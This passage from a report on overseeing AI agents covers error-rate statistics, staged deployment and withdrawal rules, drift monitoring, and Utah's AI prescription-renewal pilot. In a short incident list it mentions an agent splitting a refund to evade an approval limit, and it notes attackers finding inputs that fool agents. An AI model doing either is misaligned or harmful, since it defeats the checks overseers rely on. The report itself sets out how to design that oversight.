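The remedy is to choose the stopping rule before checking the first case. The simplest rule is to check 630 refunds, however the early ones turn out, and pass the agent if at most two are wrong. A sequential test lets the managers stop early without raising the chance of a mistake. The statistician Abraham Wald worked out the standard version in the 1940s.

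Suppose the shop would accept an error rate of 0.5% but not 2%. A wrong refund is four times as likely at 2% as at 0.5%, while a correct one is about 1.5% less likely, so about 91 correct refunds cancel the evidence from one wrong one. The agent therefore gets one point for each correct refund and loses 91 for each wrong one. It passes at 194 points, when its record is 19 times as likely at 0.5% as at 2%, and fails at −194, when its record is 19 times as likely at 2% as at 0.5%.

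An agent that makes no errors passes after 194 refunds. One that makes three errors in the first 80 or so fails. About one in 20 agents with a 2% error rate will pass, and about one in 20 with a 0.5% rate will fail, even if the managers check the results after every refund. An agent with a 1% error rate could pass or fail.

### Rare and severe failures

For a $20 refund, a bound of 1.2% is useful because it means the average loss is at most 24 cents. The managers valued the harm of revealing a customer's address to an abusive former partner at $1 million. If the agent has sent 250 emails without doing this, the same bound still allows an average harm of $12,000 per email. To lower the bound to one disclosure in a million, the shop would need 3 million emails without a disclosure. Sending that many would take more than eight years at 1,000 a day, and somebody would have to check them all.

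*Driving to Safety*, a RAND report (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), calculates how far self-driving cars would have to drive to show that they are as safe as human drivers. American drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that its cars do no worse, a company would need them to drive about 275 million miles without a death (3 divided by the human death rate). A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

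That is the best case, since it assumes that nobody dies. Estimating a fatality rate like that of human drivers to within 20% takes about 8.8 billion miles. Showing that the cars are 20% safer than people, with an 80% chance of detecting that difference if it exists, takes over 11 billion miles, or roughly 500 years for the same fleet. The smaller the difference in safety, the more miles it takes to detect. These mileage figures still hold, but fleets have grown since 2016, as Waymo's record shows, so they would now take fewer years to reach. The method also needs far fewer miles for common events. Showing that the cars have no more reported crashes per mile than human drivers takes only 1.6 million crash-free miles, a month's driving for the 100 cars.

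Software engineers had met the same obstacle earlier. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, considered an observer who starts with no opinion about how reliable a program is. After a clean period t₀, the observer should put the chance of a further clean period t at

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

If the refund agent has gone 90 days without a serious failure, that record gives it even odds of getting through the next 90 days without one, and a 20% chance of getting through the next year. Critical systems in airliners are supposed to have fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. To have even odds of running for a billion hours without failure, a system would first need a clean record of the same length, which is about 114,000 years. The requirement is not excessive, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that meets it still has about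 a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years of flying.

Finding and fixing faults during the test reduces the risk less and less, because the faults that cause frequent failures turn up first. After 40 failures in one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini describe, the expected time to the next failure was 1/22 of the time already spent testing. After 130 failures, it was 1/70.

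### What can fill the gap

A deployer can use prior knowledge about a system as well as its track record. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, use a method called conservative Bayesian inference, in which an assessor states a few limited beliefs, such as 80% confidence that a car fails in fewer than one scenario in 10,000. The calculation then uses the least favourable full set of beliefs consistent with those, so the assessor can't gain confidence from details that nobody can defend. They find that prior knowledge helps a great deal if the design gives strong reasons to expect safety before testing begins.

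Such reasons are harder to find than vendors suggest. If a vendor's last eight installations all succeeded and the shop knows nothing else, Littlewood and Strigini's formula, (n + 1)/(n + 2), gives a 90% chance that the ninth will succeed. That is encouraging if the system handles $20 refunds, but far too low if a failure could do $1 million of harm. Littlewood and Strigini also expect only a modest gain from combining a good development history with a long test free of failures. The shop would do better with a fact about the design, such as that the payment system rejects any refund larger than the order.

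Near misses build up faster than harm does. For the shop, these include refunds that a clerk stopped and attempts to change bank details that the agent's credentials blocked. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) examines one such measure, how often human drivers took over from Waymo's cars, across 51 months of testing. It is hard to know how many near misses correspond to one accident. American drivers have about 70 reported injuries for every death, but self-driving cars might cause few minor collisions and still kill people at a higher rate than human drivers do. The shop should also log near misses that led to nothing, because anyone who lists them only after an accident will tend to see every earlier oddity as a warning.

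Simulation can supply the 3 million emails in a weekend. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), revisiting their earlier paper in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, agree that cheap computing has made very long tests feasible. They add that the doubt then shifts to the test itself, including whether it can detect a wrong result. If none of the simulated customers has an abusive former partner, the agent can't fail in the way the shop fears. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues more broadly that nobody can list every sequence of actions in advance, because developers build agents to find their own way through a task.

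Limiting the possible harm is usually the best option, because it reduces how much the shop has to prove. Littlewood and Strigini cite guidelines for Britain's nuclear industry under which an operator could never assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. Any further reliability had to come from separate safety mechanisms. If the refund agent has no access to customers' addresses, a short test of its credentials can replace an impossible test of 3 million emails.

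A safety case organises evidence into a structured argument. It begins with a claim specific enough to be proved wrong, such as "the agent will not lose more than $12,000 in a day". The team breaks this into smaller claims (the payment system enforces the cap, nobody can raise the cap without a manager, each refund counts towards it), gives evidence for each, and lists the argument's assumptions. Readers can then challenge a particular step.

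The managers also have to account for doubt about the assumptions. Littlewood and Strigini suggest treating the system as failed whenever an assumption is false. Managers who are 95% confident in the claim if the assumptions hold, and 90% confident that they hold, can claim about 86% confidence overall. A team that wants to launch can still write a persuasive case with a step missing, so someone with no stake in the launch should review it.

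### When the old record stops applying

In a message quoted by Jones in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), Strigini defends Kalra and Paddock's conclusion on the conditions that neither the system nor its use changes and that clean driving is the only evidence. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), which derives statistical limits for agents on multi-step tasks, also warns that its results rest on assumptions that audits do not test. Several of these assumptions do not hold for AI agents, but part of the old record usually still counts as evidence.

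**The developer updates the model.** The old error rate then belongs to a system the shop no longer uses. Even a repair can introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini see no limit to how much worse it could make the system. Evidence about caps and permissions outside the model survives, as does the list of past mistakes, which the shop can use as tests. It can also rescue part of the error rate by running the new version on old cases. The new version can be wrong only where the old one was wrong or where the two disagree, so

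new error rate ≤ old error rate + rate of disagreement

If the versions agree on 1,000 randomly chosen past cases, they disagree on at most about 0.3% of such cases, and the old bound of 1.2% becomes 1.5%. Combining two 95% bounds lowers the confidence to about 90%.

**The cases change.** Suppose the agent gets 0.5% of ordinary refunds wrong and 5% of refunds on gifts. If gifts rise from 2% of refunds to 20% after Christmas, the overall error rate rises from about 0.6% to 1.4%, although the agent is no worse at either kind. The shop should therefore keep a separate record for each kind of case, which means that a new kind starts with no record.

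*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) calculates how much a general record is worth in new conditions. In its example, a self-driving car moves from winter to summer, and an assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous. A thousand clean winter scenarios then replace about 120 summer ones. More winter driving eventually adds almost nothing, because the result also depends on the assessor's starting beliefs. The shop could use this reasoning when it moves from the Christmas rush to a quiet February, but not when it moves back to the busier season.

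Customers learn which complaints get them money, and clerks grow less careful, so last spring's results may not reflect how people behave now. The record for lost parcels remains more reliable because the agent uses the courier's data instead of the customer's story. For other refunds, the managers can count only the last 30 days of results. At 60 checked refunds a day, a month with no errors found still puts an upper bound of about 0.17% on the error rate, provided the clerks miss nothing.

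**Attackers choose the inputs.** A wording that fools the agent might turn up once in 100,000 ordinary messages, but a thief who finds it will send it every time. The thief can also retry, and an attack that works 1% of the time has a 26% chance of working at least once in 30 attempts. An error rate measured on honest customers therefore gives no upper bound on theft. Evidence is still useful for limits that hold whatever the message contains, such as a cap enforced by the payment system. Failed attacks by skilled testers are also evidence, though mainly of how much effort a thief would need.

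**Copies of an agent share the same faults.** A vendor may report a million clean refunds across a thousand shops, but they are not a million independent cases. Suppose a shop's 250 clean refunds all depended on the same ten clauses of its policy, and the agent treats every case under a clause alike. The refunds then count as only ten cases when estimating how the agent will handle an eleventh clause, which puts the 95% upper bound on its failure rate at 25.9%. The refunds are still evidence about the ten familiar clauses.

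Adding a different agent as a checker helps less than it would if the two agents' mistakes were independent. In that case, two agents that each miss 1% of errors would together miss one in 10,000. Littlewood and Strigini report that separately built programs tend to fail on the same difficult inputs, so the real figure would be higher. The shop can learn from the other copies if the vendor tells it about every fault the day a customer finds it. It could also install updates a week after everyone else, although that works only while some other shop is willing to go first.

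## Stages of deployment and rules for promotion and withdrawal

A deployer that cannot prove in advance that an agent is safe can still limit the harm the agent does while evidence builds up. In a staged deployment, the deployer expands the agent's use or autonomy in steps, taking each step only if evidence from the previous one supports it. Promoting an agent means supervising it less, and withdrawing it means returning to closer supervision or removing it from the task.

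### Five stages

The usual first stage is shadow mode, in which the refund agent's decisions on live requests are only logged and clerks do the work as before. This lets the shop see how the agent handles current requests rather than past ones. If the agent and the clerks disagree on 5% of the 1,000 daily requests, a senior clerk has 50 cases a day to settle, and will find that the first clerk was wrong in some of them. The senior clerk should also read some cases where the agent and the first clerk agree, since both can make the same mistake.

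Shadow mode can't show how customers react to the agent. If the agent would have asked for a photograph and the clerk didn't, nobody finds out what the photograph would have shown. Shadow mode does customers little harm, although the agent reads their personal data. It should end after a number of cases that the managers fixed beforehand, and the agent should then either move to the next stage or go back for more work. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is considering "shadow deployment" as one way to check medical devices built on generative AI, according to *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the law firm Arnold & Porter's summary of an FDA discussion paper.

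In the next stage, a clerk must approve every output before it takes effect. The shop can now see which decisions clerks correct and how customers respond to the agent's replies. Harm comes from the errors clerks miss. At the 2% error rate and 70% detection rate assumed earlier, three or four wrong refunds still go out each day, costing about $72.

Prior approval should end for one kind of request at a time, when the agent meets a promotion rule for that kind. If it continues much longer, clerks check less carefully as the approvals pile up. Even so, the shop may never want to end prior approval for a $5,000 refund.

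At the third stage, refunds go out immediately, and a clerk reads all of them the next morning. The clerk no longer affects the result, so the record shows how the agent performs alone. The clerk can also see what an approver can't, such as the customer's answer or a courier's report that arrived overnight. The shop may recover some of the $240 it loses on an ordinary day, but a misread clause could still cost it $12,000 before anyone looks. Reading everything takes about as much time as approving everything, so a few weeks of this are enough. Actions that nobody can reverse, such as emailing a customer's address, should not enter this stage.

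Once the clerk reads only a sample, say 60 of the 600 refunds, nobody sees nine out of ten errors. The shop accepts those losses because it saves most of the clerk's time and still gets an estimate of the error rate. The estimate builds up slowly. At 60 a day, the clerk takes five days to read 300 refunds, and if 2% of refunds are for gifts, only about six of the 300 will be. The clerk should therefore read extra cases of the rare kinds. This stage can end when each kind has a long enough record, or when the error rate is high enough to trigger a withdrawal.

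At the last stage, the agent acts within limits under monitoring. Software checks every payment against the limits on amounts and totals, and people see only alarms and the cases the agent escalates. They therefore learn little about ordinary errors, because customers who receive too much money seldom complain. The possible loss is the daily cap multiplied by the number of days until someone notices the problem, so a clerk should keep auditing a small random sample, perhaps 20 refunds a day, for as long as the agent is in use.

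Research is also thinner for this stage. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) reviews work on agents that help run computer networks and IT systems. It finds comparatively strong evidence for agents that look up information and diagnose faults, but much less complete evidence for agents that change settings or operate without a person.

### Widening by users, cases and amounts

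The shop can also keep supervision the same and widen the agent's use. It might start with a tenth of customers, with lost parcels only, or with refunds below $20. Engineers often use a canary rollout, in which they release a change to a small part of a system first and reverse it if a preset warning sign appears. Bilal and colleagues include canary rollouts among the checks that an agent with the power to change a network should be unable to bypass.

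The first tenth of customers should be chosen at random. If the shop picks regular customers who write clearly, good results are weak evidence of how the agent will do with everyone else. Raising the refund amount needs even more care, because an agent that has correctly paid 3,000 refunds of $20 has no record at $500, where thieves have more to gain and will try harder.

Managers should also change one thing at a time. If the shop raises the limit from $50 to $200 in the same week that it ends prior approval, and errors then double, nobody can tell which change to reverse.

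### The Digital Apprentice rule

Most descriptions of staged deployment let managers decide when an agent is ready for promotion, but *The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) proposes an exact rule. The agent has a separate tier for each skill. At first it only observes people at work. At tier L0 it writes drafts in isolation, and a supervisor reviews all of them. At L1 a person approves each output before it takes effect. At L2 the agent acts by itself under continuous monitoring, and a person handles exceptions.

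Moving from observation to L0 takes only a person's authorisation. Later promotions depend on the correction rate, measured over a window of consecutive outputs:

correction rate = outputs that a person corrected ÷ outputs in the window

The agent moves up a tier only if it meets all of these conditions:

- The correction rate is lower than it was three windows earlier.
- The correction rate is at or below a fixed ceiling.
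- If the organisation has a validated way to score quality, a set share of the outputs in the window reach a minimum score.
- A person has authorised the promotion, and there is a record of it.

The agent drops back automatically when the correction rate rises above a second limit, or when its inputs become too unlike those it has handled before. To return, it has to meet all the promotion conditions again, including a new authorisation. It makes sense for withdrawal to be easier than promotion, because a late withdrawal leads to wrong refunds, while a late promotion only takes up more of the clerks' time.

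Suppose the shop applies the rule to refunds for broken parcels. There are 60 a day, and a clerk approves each one. The managers set a window of 300 refunds, or five days, and a ceiling of 2%.

| Window | Refunds corrected | Correction rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 of 300 | 6.0% |
| 2 | 12 of 300 | 4.0% |
| 3 | 7 of 300 | 2.3% |
| 4 | 4 of 300 | 1.3% |

The correction rate in window 4 is lower than in window 1 and below the ceiling. The shop also requires 95% of replies to score at least 0.8 on a tool that rates them from 0 to 1, and 291 replies (97%) do so in window 4. A manager signs the authorisation, and the agent moves up after 20 days. By the method behind the rule of three, four corrections in 300 replies still leave an upper bound of about 3% on the true rate, so a manager who wants to be confident that the true rate is below 2% needs a longer window.

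Weber and Taneja's tiers go straight from prior approval to autonomy. The shop adds a step between them, in which a clerk checks each day's 60 refunds the morning after they go out. It sets the withdrawal limit at corrections to 4% of the last 300 refunds. Over the first five days the clerk corrects 1, 1, 2, 1 and 1 refunds, or 2%. Then customers start returning Christmas gifts, and the clerk corrects four refunds on day 6 and five on day 7. The rate rises to 3% and then to 4.3%, so the system puts refunds for broken parcels back under prior approval without waiting for a manager. The nine wrong refunds on those two days cost about $180, at $20 each.

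The improvement condition can favour a worse agent over a better one. An agent that has improved from a 10% correction rate to 2% can meet it, but an agent with a steady rate of 1% can't. If an agent had no corrections in the window three earlier, it can't be promoted however well it does. An agent can also appear to improve by chance. With a true rate of 2% throughout, it would show an improvement in about 44% of comparisons between windows of 300. A shop could fix the main problem by also accepting an agent that has stayed below the ceiling for three consecutive windows.

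Nobody has shown that the promotion rule works in practice. Weber and Taneja, who both work at the company Pheo, ran a small pilot, but it tested the quality of outputs, not the rule, and no agent gained or lost autonomy. One language model answered 40 to 60 prompts in each condition, and another graded the answers. The average score rose from 0.717 to 0.957 after the system had drawn on a professional's methods, but the pilot reported no margins of error.

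### When few corrections mean little

Weber and Taneja concede that a low correction rate can come from a good agent or from a reviewer who has stopped checking. Suppose the shop's agent got 18 refunds wrong in every window, an error rate of 6%. If the clerk caught all 18 in the first window, 12 in the second, seven in the third and four in the fourth, the record would be the same as in the shop's table, and the agent would be promoted without having improved.

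The withdrawal rule has the same weakness, because it also depends on corrections. A clerk who has stopped reading will never trigger it.

Weber and Taneja recommend seeded checks, the planted errors described earlier, but their formula doesn't use the detection rate those checks produce. The shop could divide the correction rate by the detection rate. If the clerk catches 14 of 20 planted errors (70%), the 1.3% correction rate in window 4 becomes about 1.9%, which is still below the ceiling. If the clerk catches only five, it becomes 5.3% and the agent stays at its current stage. Twenty planted errors give only a rough detection rate, so the managers might also refuse any promotion when the clerk has caught fewer than half.

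### Watching for drift

After promotion, an agent's performance can gradually get worse, which engineers call drift. Some signs of drift appear before the error rate changes. The share of gift requests may rise, customers may start writing in another language, or the share of cases the agent escalates may fall from 10% to 4%. Each of these is a reason to read more cases, though none proves that anything is wrong.

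An overall score can hide drift. In Weber and Taneja's pilot, requests on a new topic lowered the average score only from 0.957 to 0.930, but the score for giving a clear, realistic next step was 0.770. A different way of producing answers raised that score to 0.905. The shop should likewise track amounts, reasons and replies separately.

A control limit helps managers to separate a real change from ordinary luck. Factories have used such limits since the 1920s, when Walter Shewhart of Bell Labs introduced them. Suppose a clerk reads a random 60 refunds a day and normally finds that 2% are wrong, or 1.2 a day on average. The usual limit is three standard deviations above the average:

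1.2 + 3 × √(60 × 0.02 × 0.98) ≈ 4.5

Five wrong refunds in one day would therefore trigger an investigation. If the error rate has not changed, this happens by chance about once in 140 days. If the rate jumps to 8%, the alarm comes after about two days on average. If it rises to 4%, the alarm takes about 11 days, and by then the extra errors across all 600 daily refunds have cost about $2,600. A running total over several weeks would catch a small, lasting rise sooner.

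Too few errors can also be a warning. If the true error rate is 2%, the clerk has about a 0.2% chance of finding no errors for five days in a row. If that happens, the agent may have improved, but the managers should first check whether the clerk is still reviewing the agent's work.

The control limit depends on what is normal for this agent, and the withdrawal limit depends on how much loss the shop will accept. An agent whose error rate rises from 0.2% to 1% has clearly changed, but the shop might still keep it running while someone finds out why.

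Weber and Taneja distinguish three causes of drift, which need different responses. If the people whose work the agent learned from have changed their methods, the agent needs new examples. If the agent has got worse, the organisation should go back to an earlier version and review more of its work. The third possible cause is that the reviewers have changed their standards. If the clerks' new supervisor is strict about tone, corrections will rise even though the agent's writing hasn't changed, and the shop has to grade some old replies by the new standard before comparing them with new ones.

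### Incidents, expiry dates and fallback

Some events are too serious to count only as part of an overall error rate. The managers should list these events before launch and decide how to respond to each. If the agent reveals a customer's address, it loses access to customer records until someone has investigated. If it tries to split a refund to avoid the approval limit, it goes back to needing approval before it acts. If two customers report the same fault on the same day, the managers might pause only that kind of request.

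Each grant of autonomy should also have an expiry date. If no manager renews it, the agent returns to the previous stage. Without an expiry date, an agent can keep its authority for years after the manager who granted it has left and the work has changed. The shop might grant autonomy for 90 days at a time, with one grant ending in late November, before the Christmas rush. To renew, a manager would need the last month's error rate, the clerks' detection rate and a list of what has changed. Managers can start renewing grants automatically, so they should have to write down a reason each time.

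These rules work only if someone can take over the work. If the shop has kept only one of its clerks, who can handle about 240 requests a day, a full withdrawal adds 760 to the backlog every day. Managers in that position will be tempted to ignore the alarm or raise the limit.

One answer is to have people permanently handle a random tenth of requests, which takes a little over three hours a day. This keeps at least one clerk in practice and gives the shop current human results to compare with the agent's. The shop also needs to know where it would find other clerks if it withdrew the agent. They could be staff in other departments who work a refund shift every few months. The shop can reduce their workload by withdrawing the agent only from the affected kind of request, or by telling customers that refunds will take a week. It may also be able to fall back on an earlier version of the agent,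 if the vendor still runs it and it doesn't have the same fault.

### What a model update should reset

When the agent is updated, the shop has to decide how far back to move it through the stages. If the developer releases a new version every month and the agent has to repeat all four five-day windows each time, it will spend two-thirds of its time under prior approval. If it never has to repeat any, the shop will be relying on the record of an earlier version.

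A manufacturer of a medical device that contains AI can submit a predetermined change control plan to the FDA together with the device. If the FDA authorises both, the manufacturer can later make the changes in the plan without applying again. The FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that the plan describe the changes, explain how the manufacturer will develop, test and introduce them, and assess their effects.

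Under FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), the previous edition, the manufacturer sets the pass marks for each change in advance and should test on data that it did not use for training, generally from different sites. If a retrained model misses its pass mark, the manufacturer can't introduce it under the plan. Departing from the plan generally makes the device illegal to sell across state lines, and a significant change outside the plan is likely to need a new application. Healthcare Dive adds that changes must stay within the device's intended use.

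A shop could write a similar plan for its agent, with managers in the regulator's place.

| Change | What remains of the old record | What the agent must do |
|---|---|---|
| New template for replies | The record on decisions and amounts | Send replies only after approval, for one window |
| New clause in the refund policy | The record on requests that the clause doesn't affect | Return to prior approval for requests under the clause |
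| New model version | Limits enforced outside the model, and past mistakes to use as tests | Pass the full test and shadow mode, then work under prior approval for one window |
| New power, such as changing bank details | Nothing for actions that use it | Wait for a new assessment, because the plan doesn't cover it |

Small losses can add up over many updates. An agent that gets 0.2 percentage points worse with each of ten versions ends up 2 points worse, though each version looks much like the last. The FDA has a rule that guards against a similar problem when a manufacturer seeks clearance for a new device by comparing it with an older one. If the older device has changed under a plan, the manufacturer must use the version from before those changes. The shop should likewise compare each new version with both the previous version and the one that first passed its tests.

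Most manufacturers of AI-enabled devices have not used these plans, according to research covering 2023 to 2025 reported in RAPS's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. The plans also assume that a manufacturer knows what will change and when, but many generative AI products rely on a model that another company develops and can update. In August 2026 the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that changes no policy and is open for comment until 19 October. According to another law firm's summary, Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the agency wants to know how device makers can detect and respond to updates by the model's developer, for example through contracts or technical controls.

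The agency is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. That would bring its approach closer to staged deployment, but patients would bear some of the risk while evidence was gathered. Formal rules are still some way off. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reported on 2 October that the FDA's priorities for fiscal year 2027 include draft guidance on generative AI and final guidance on managing AI-enabled devices throughout their use.

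A shop that rents its model can ask the vendor for a fixed version and two weeks' notice of any change. It can also run the same 50 old requests through the agent every night and count how many answers differ from the night before. Some will always differ because agents are inconsistent. But if three answers usually change and one night 15 do, the shop should go back to approving the agent's actions in advance and ask the vendor what happened.

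## Staged deployments in medicine, law and driving

Regulators and companies have already taken some AI systems through stages like those planned for the refund agent. Four cases have public records detailed enough to follow: prescription renewals in Utah, breast screening in Sweden, debt claims in England and driverless taxis in California.

### Utah's prescription renewals

Patients who have taken the same blood-pressure pill for years still need a clinician to renew the prescription periodically. In Utah, an AI system from Doctronic now does most of this work. Doctronic charged $4 a renewal at launch, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*. The patient proves their identity, photographs the pill bottle, and answers questions about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent changes in health. The system checks the bottle against Surescripts,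 a US network of prescription records, then either recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a doctor.

Under Utah law, only licensed clinicians may decide to renew a prescription, so the state had to waive some of its rules. It did so in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). Although the title calls it a draft, all the parties signed it in October 2025. For 12 months, the state's Division of Professional Licensing will not act against Doctronic for unlicensed practice when the system authorises a renewal. The agreement makes a similar promise to any doctor whose only role in a renewal is as the named prescriber, and it relaxes some rules on remote care. Patients can still sue if the system harms them, and the state can end the agreement at any time and for any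 reason.

The agreement lists 192 drugs and drug combinations, including atorvastatin for cholesterol and sertraline for depression. (The press has reported 190 or 191.) The system may not renew controlled substances, start a new treatment or change a dose. In a May 2026 memo, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) adds that the list leaves out injections, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. The last exclusion is hard to reconcile with the list, which includes the blood thinner apixaban and the diuretic chlorthalidone. In the same memo, the office proposes laboratory tests for patients who take either drug.

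The system must escalate a case to a doctor when the case is complex or the information conflicts. Patients can ask for a human review at any point. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI system and can query it with a Doctronic doctor.

### Three phases and the number 250

The agreement sets out three phases of review.

| Phase | Cases | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 patients | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
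| 2 | Next 1,000 patients | Every renewal, after it has gone out |
| 3 | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |

In January 2026 Becker's Hospital Review wrote that doctors would review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medicine, but the signed agreement counted the first 250 patients overall. The state has since changed the rule, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Each group of medicines now moves to phase two separately, after 250 prescriptions within that group, and only if the office approves. The drug list has nine classes, so if the groups follow those classes, doctors will review at least 2,250 renewals in advance.

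The new rule is much better. Under the old one, prior approval for blood thinners could have ended after 250 patients on cholesterol pills and antihistamines, even though the system might have had almost no record with blood thinners. Under the new rule, though, a rarely used group, such as eye drops for glaucoma, may stay in phase one for a long time.

The agreement requires doctors to review all cases in phase two, but Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes the phase as a check on 10% of them.

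A more serious gap is that the agreement lists what Doctronic must measure, including how often doctors agree with its system, but sets no pass mark. Utah's later agreement with Legion Health, whose system renews psychiatric medicines, does set one. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, doctors must agree with Legion's system more than 98% of the time over the first 250 requests and more than 99% over the next 1,000.

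### What the first five months showed

In May 2026 Utah published results from the first five months of its AI prescribing pilot. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%, as TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports. Doctors agreed with 91% of the recommendations and 69% of the escalations.

| Requests | System's decision | Reviewing doctor's view |
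|---|---|---|
| 66 | Renew | Renewal was appropriate |
| 6 | Renew | More information needed, such as a laboratory result |
| 19 | Escalate | Escalation was appropriate |
| 9 | Escalate | System was too cautious |

Some accounts give 97% instead of 91%. According to Fierce Healthcare, a second doctor looked at the cases where the first wanted more information, and in 97% of all cases at least one doctor thought the renewal was appropriate. This procedure can only raise the figure, because a second look at the approvals might have found some that the first doctor should have questioned. The 91% is therefore the better guide to how often a single doctor would have signed the renewal.

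Doctronic's own doctors reviewed the cases, and neither news account gives the number. If there were 180 recommendations (72% of 250), the 95% interval would be about 86% to 94% for a 91% agreement rate and about 94% to 99% for a 97% rate. Both rates would fall short of Legion's 98% mark.

That comparison may be unfair to Doctronic, whose system handles a much wider range of medicines. Doctors also disagree with one another. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, slides for the state's medical licensing board, reports that reviewers agreed with the system about as often as with each other, and that the disagreements mostly involved mild risks. If so, even an excellent doctor might not reach 98%, and agreement with a doctor is a poor substitute for data on what happened to patients.

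There is less evidence on how patients fared. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* stated that nobody had reported a serious safety incident. Outside testers had found weaknesses that a hostile user might exploit, but the office thought ordinary users were unlikely to be harmed. It did not yet have robust evidence that the pilot helped anyone, because it had scheduled most measurements of benefit for later phases.

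Doctronic is already considering changes. Its co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals, given how often doctors found it too cautious. The tuned system would differ from the one on which the existing record is based. The state has said it is in no hurry for the system to become less cautious.

### The licensing board's objection

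Eleven of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter on 20 April calling on the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They had learned of the pilot only after it began. They argued that a renewal is a clinical decision, in which a doctor checks for side effects, new drug interactions and a dose that no longer suits the patient. A patient who keeps renewing without these checks may spend years on the wrong treatment.

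The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials replied that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that a doctor still approved every renewal. They also complained that the board had sent its letter outside a public meeting and pointed out that the board's role was advisory.

The reply is a good answer to the claim that patients were then in danger, if the doctors were checking carefully. It answers the board's main point less well, which applies mostly to phases two and three. The American College of Physicians objected to any system that approves renewals without a doctor reviewing them at the time. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, similarly warned that human review would become occasional after the first batch of cases.

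Other criticism concerned the evidence before launch. Doctronic's application relied on a company study of 500 urgent-care consultations, in which its system's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases. Urgent care is a different job from renewing a long-term prescription. Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) summarises an article by Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of health policy and law. She found the evidence thin, saw no plan for an independent evaluation, and noted that Doctronic's terms of service disclaimed liability. She added that an expiring prescription gives doctors a reason to see a patient, which the pilot could remove.

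### What the state changed

The office acted on several of these criticisms. In its May memo, it proposed that Doctronic delete a clause stating that the company could not be liable for malpractice, and lift a cap on damages that could be as low as $200. The office also commissioned an independent review of the data and set up a working group with the licensing board. The state's slides now list Mello as one of its outside advisers.

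The memo also recommended removing flecainide, which treats an irregular heartbeat, from the drug list. For apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel, which reduce clotting, it proposed questions about bleeding before each renewal, a first supply of 30 days, and a doctor's visit at about day 90. The state has since removed flecainide and butalbital, a barbiturate in some headache pills.

The office decided not to require full health records, because about 22% of adults in Utah have no regular source of primary care and many would lose access to the service. A full record might show that a patient's kidneys have got worse, which a record of dispensed drugs doesn't. The office admitted that this information matters most for long-term conditions, which are what the pilot covers. It recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or accept a free video appointment, and note why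 any decline. This compromise is reasonable while doctors approve every renewal, but it becomes harder to defend once they stop, because a doctor who reads the same incomplete information afterwards can't see what was missing either.

In October 2026 a doctor still had to approve each recommendation before it reached a pharmacy, according to Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026), a Hungarian news report. The 12-month agreement ended that month, and any continuation needed a new decision from the office.

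By then the state had moved on to riskier tasks. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes three more pilots, which the state announced on 5 October. August AI will renew prescriptions. Expect Fitness will use AI to draft exercise plans for pelvic-floor conditions, which physical therapists will review at first. Nolla Health's system will examine photographs of a patient's face and write initial prescriptions for mild or moderate acne.

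In Nolla's first stage, which lasts four weeks and covers at least 100 patients, two physicians must approve every prescription, according to The Western Journal's *AI Is Replacing Doctors Already*. In later stages, prescriptions are reviewed after they are issued, and then through monthly checks. A hundred patients is a small number for a system that makes diagnoses, but the harm should be limited because it can prescribe only creams and other skin treatments. Utah also signed agreements with two large health systems, and KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026) reports that outside evaluators will help oversee the new work.

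### Sweden's mammography trial

In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram. Most scans are clear, so the second reading usually finds nothing. The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), led by Kristina Lång of Lund University, tested whether an AI risk score could pick out the scans that need two readers.

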